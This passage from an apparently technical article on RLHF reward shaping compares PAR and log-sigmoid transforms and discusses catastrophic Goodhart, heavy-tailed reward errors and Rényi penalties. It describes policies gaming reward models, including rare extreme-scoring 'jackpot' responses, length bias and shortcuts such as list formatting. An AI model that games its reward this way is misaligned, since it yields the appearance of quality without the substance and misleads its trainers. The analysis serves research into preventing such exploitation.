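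Two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons from a PPO run with PAR and preferred the policy's response 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. This makes the automatic judge more credible, but the sample contained no responses from the raw-score runs.

PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage was that training could stop at any point over a longer period and still give a good policy, and the reward levelling off signalled when to stop. PAR also made little difference with Qwen3-4B-Base, where GRPO ended slightly higher with raw scores (84%) than with PAR (81%). With Llama3.1-8B, DPO reached about 74%, compared with 62% for GRPO with PAR.

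### The log-sigmoid and very bad responses

The log-sigmoid in the first table comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, a different team from the one that corrected Anthropic's labels. They call a response good if a labeler would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want a policy that favours responses in proportion to a power of their probability of being good:

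$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

The best policy for a reward u under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref · exp(u/β). The two expressions match if u is the logarithm of P(good), and the Bradley-Terry formula supplies that probability:

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

In their example, two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and β = 1, optimisation multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10, although a reader might hardly notice the difference and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 10²⁰ with raw scores and 1.2 with the log-sigmoid.

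PAR and the log-sigmoid behave almost identically for very good responses but not for very bad ones.

| Centred score | PAR | PAR slope | Log-sigmoid | Log-sigmoid slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | −8.00 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | −0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Improving a response from −8 to −3 raises the reward by 0.05 under PAR and by 4.95 under the log-sigmoid. PAR therefore barely rewards the policy for improving its worst responses until they come close to the reference. The log-sigmoid rewards these improvements strongly, but it has no lower limit, so one terrible response can still produce a huge error in the value function.

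Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested their log-sigmoid transform with PPO on Anthropic's dialogues. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of the supervised model's scores for each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. They trained policies at many KL coefficients and found that the transform gave higher win rates than the untransformed reward at every KL divergence from the supervised model. Comparing policies at equal KL largely rules out the possibility that the transform helped only by strengthening the KL penalty.

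Policies trained with the log-sigmoid produced fewer responses with very high scores and fewer with very low ones. They also relied less on shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

Neither half of the transform worked alone. Subtracting the reference score left the results unchanged, as expected, because it only shifts the scores. Applying the log-sigmoid to uncentred scores made the results worse, because the offset between prompts then determines where the curve flattens. Fu and colleagues likewise found that a sigmoid without centring did much worse than PAR. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) groups PAR with an earlier method that only subtracts baseline scores, and says both reduce reward hacking by using a baseline. The unchanged results from subtraction alone suggest that a baseline does little to reduce overoptimization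 unless a curve is applied afterwards.

The log-sigmoid performed worse in Fu and colleagues' comparison than in the original study, and using a single KL coefficient may have contributed. If a prompt's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average supervised response scores 1.04 below the 85th percentile, and the log-sigmoid's slope at that score is 0.74. PAR starts near its maximum slope of 0.25. With the same KL coefficient, a small increase in score at the start of training therefore raises the log-sigmoid reward about three times as much as the PAR reward.

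### Rare responses with enormous scores

The strongest theoretical reason to bound the reward concerns the tail of the score distribution, or how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a response's score as its true quality plus an error. They prove that if the reference model's scores have a heavy tail and a finite average, then for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

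To build such a policy, choose a high threshold t. The policy writes responses that score above t with probability c/t and otherwise imitates the reference model. The average score rises by about c or more, however high t is, while the KL is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\text{score} > t)}$$

The next table works this out for c = 10 and two invented tails.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL if P(score > t) = t⁻³ | KL if P(score > t) = e⁻ᵗ |
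|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

As the jackpots become larger and rarer, the KL goes to zero with the heavy tail (third column) and approaches 10 with the light tail (last column). At the highest threshold, the policy writes ordinary responses 99.99% of the time, so people would notice almost no change. If true quality has a light tail, its average must return to the reference model's level as the KL goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

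The result holds even if the error depends on quality, but it requires the score to depend only on the finished text, as it does with a standard reward model. A model with limited text length can produce only finitely many texts, so its scores can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but they can follow a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters. The proof shows only that such a policy exists, and Kwa and colleagues think real training would more likely raise the score and the KL together.

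A bounded reward limits how much a policy can raise its average reward through a few responses with extreme scores. PAR applies a sigmoid to each response's centred score before averaging, so moving 0.01% of responses from a score of 0 to 100,000 raises the average reward by only 0.00005. Applying the sigmoid after averaging would instead give 0.99995, close to the maximum, because the policy's average raw score is 10. Kwa and colleagues warn that an objective that bounds the average in this way would leave near-optimal policies with no real gain in quality.

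They then measured the scores of two open reward models, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama 2 chat model, Starling's scores roughly followed a bell curve, which has a light tail. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked light-tailed, but it was unclear whether Starling's were.

Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average score. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, but it found no sequence that scored high enough to raise the average much if produced only rarely.

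Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for the overoptimization in published PPO runs. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error has light tails, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if quality is unbounded and independent of the error. They suspect that independence fails in practice. In one counterexample, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within 1 of the average receive a random error with a larger spread, and all others receive none. The errors average zero at every quality level, yet a score above 6 is over a million times more likely to come from a middling response with a large positive error than from an excellent response. As selection for higher scores gets stronger, average quality returns to its starting level.

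*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) leaves the reward unbounded and replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to responses whose probability has risen enormously. In the last row of the table, the policy makes the jackpot responses about 10¹¹ times more likely. The KL is 0.002, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 16 and keeps growing as t rises. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget prevents unlimited reward inflation for sub-Weibull tails, a class that includes some heavy tails but not power laws such as t⁻³.

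### Wrong rankings and flattened differences

A bound limits the damage from a response that the reward model greatly overrates, but it doesn't correct the reward model's ranking. PAR and the log-sigmoid both preserve the order of responses to the same prompt. If a reward model adds 0.05 for every extra word, a response that matches the reference in quality but has 50 more words still gets a reward of 0.92 under PAR instead of 0.50. In Fu and colleagues' GRPO run with Llama3.1-8B, the win rate also declined with PAR, though less than with raw scores. To change the ranking, engineers need better labels or a different reward model, such as Duan and colleagues' sparse one.

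Bounding the reward also shrinks real differences between good responses. Consider two responses that beat the reference 95% and 99% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, 84% of labelers would prefer the second, but PAR separates them by only 0.04. At β = 0.05, that gap would offset an extra KL of 0.8, compared with 33 for the raw reward gap. Shrinking the gap makes sense if the reward model can't distinguish such responses, but it weakens a useful training signal if it can. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, whose reward needs to reflect the full size of its largest gains and losses.

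When a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the best-fitting reward gap between two responses never exceeds 1.10. The sigmoid's slope at that gap is still three quarters of its maximum, so the bound has little effect. The bound does more to limit the inflated gaps that a reward model memorises from single labels, and high scores for text unlike its training data.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) objects to reward shaping in general on the grounds that every added component gives the policy something new to exploit. PAR is less exposed to this problem than most shaping methods, since the frozen model writes the reference responses and the policy can't influence them. An unrepresentative reference can still distort the reward. If it scores 2 below the policy's typical response, that response starts with a reward of 0.88, where the slope is only 0.10, so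 PPO learns less from that prompt even if the policy could still improve a lot on it.
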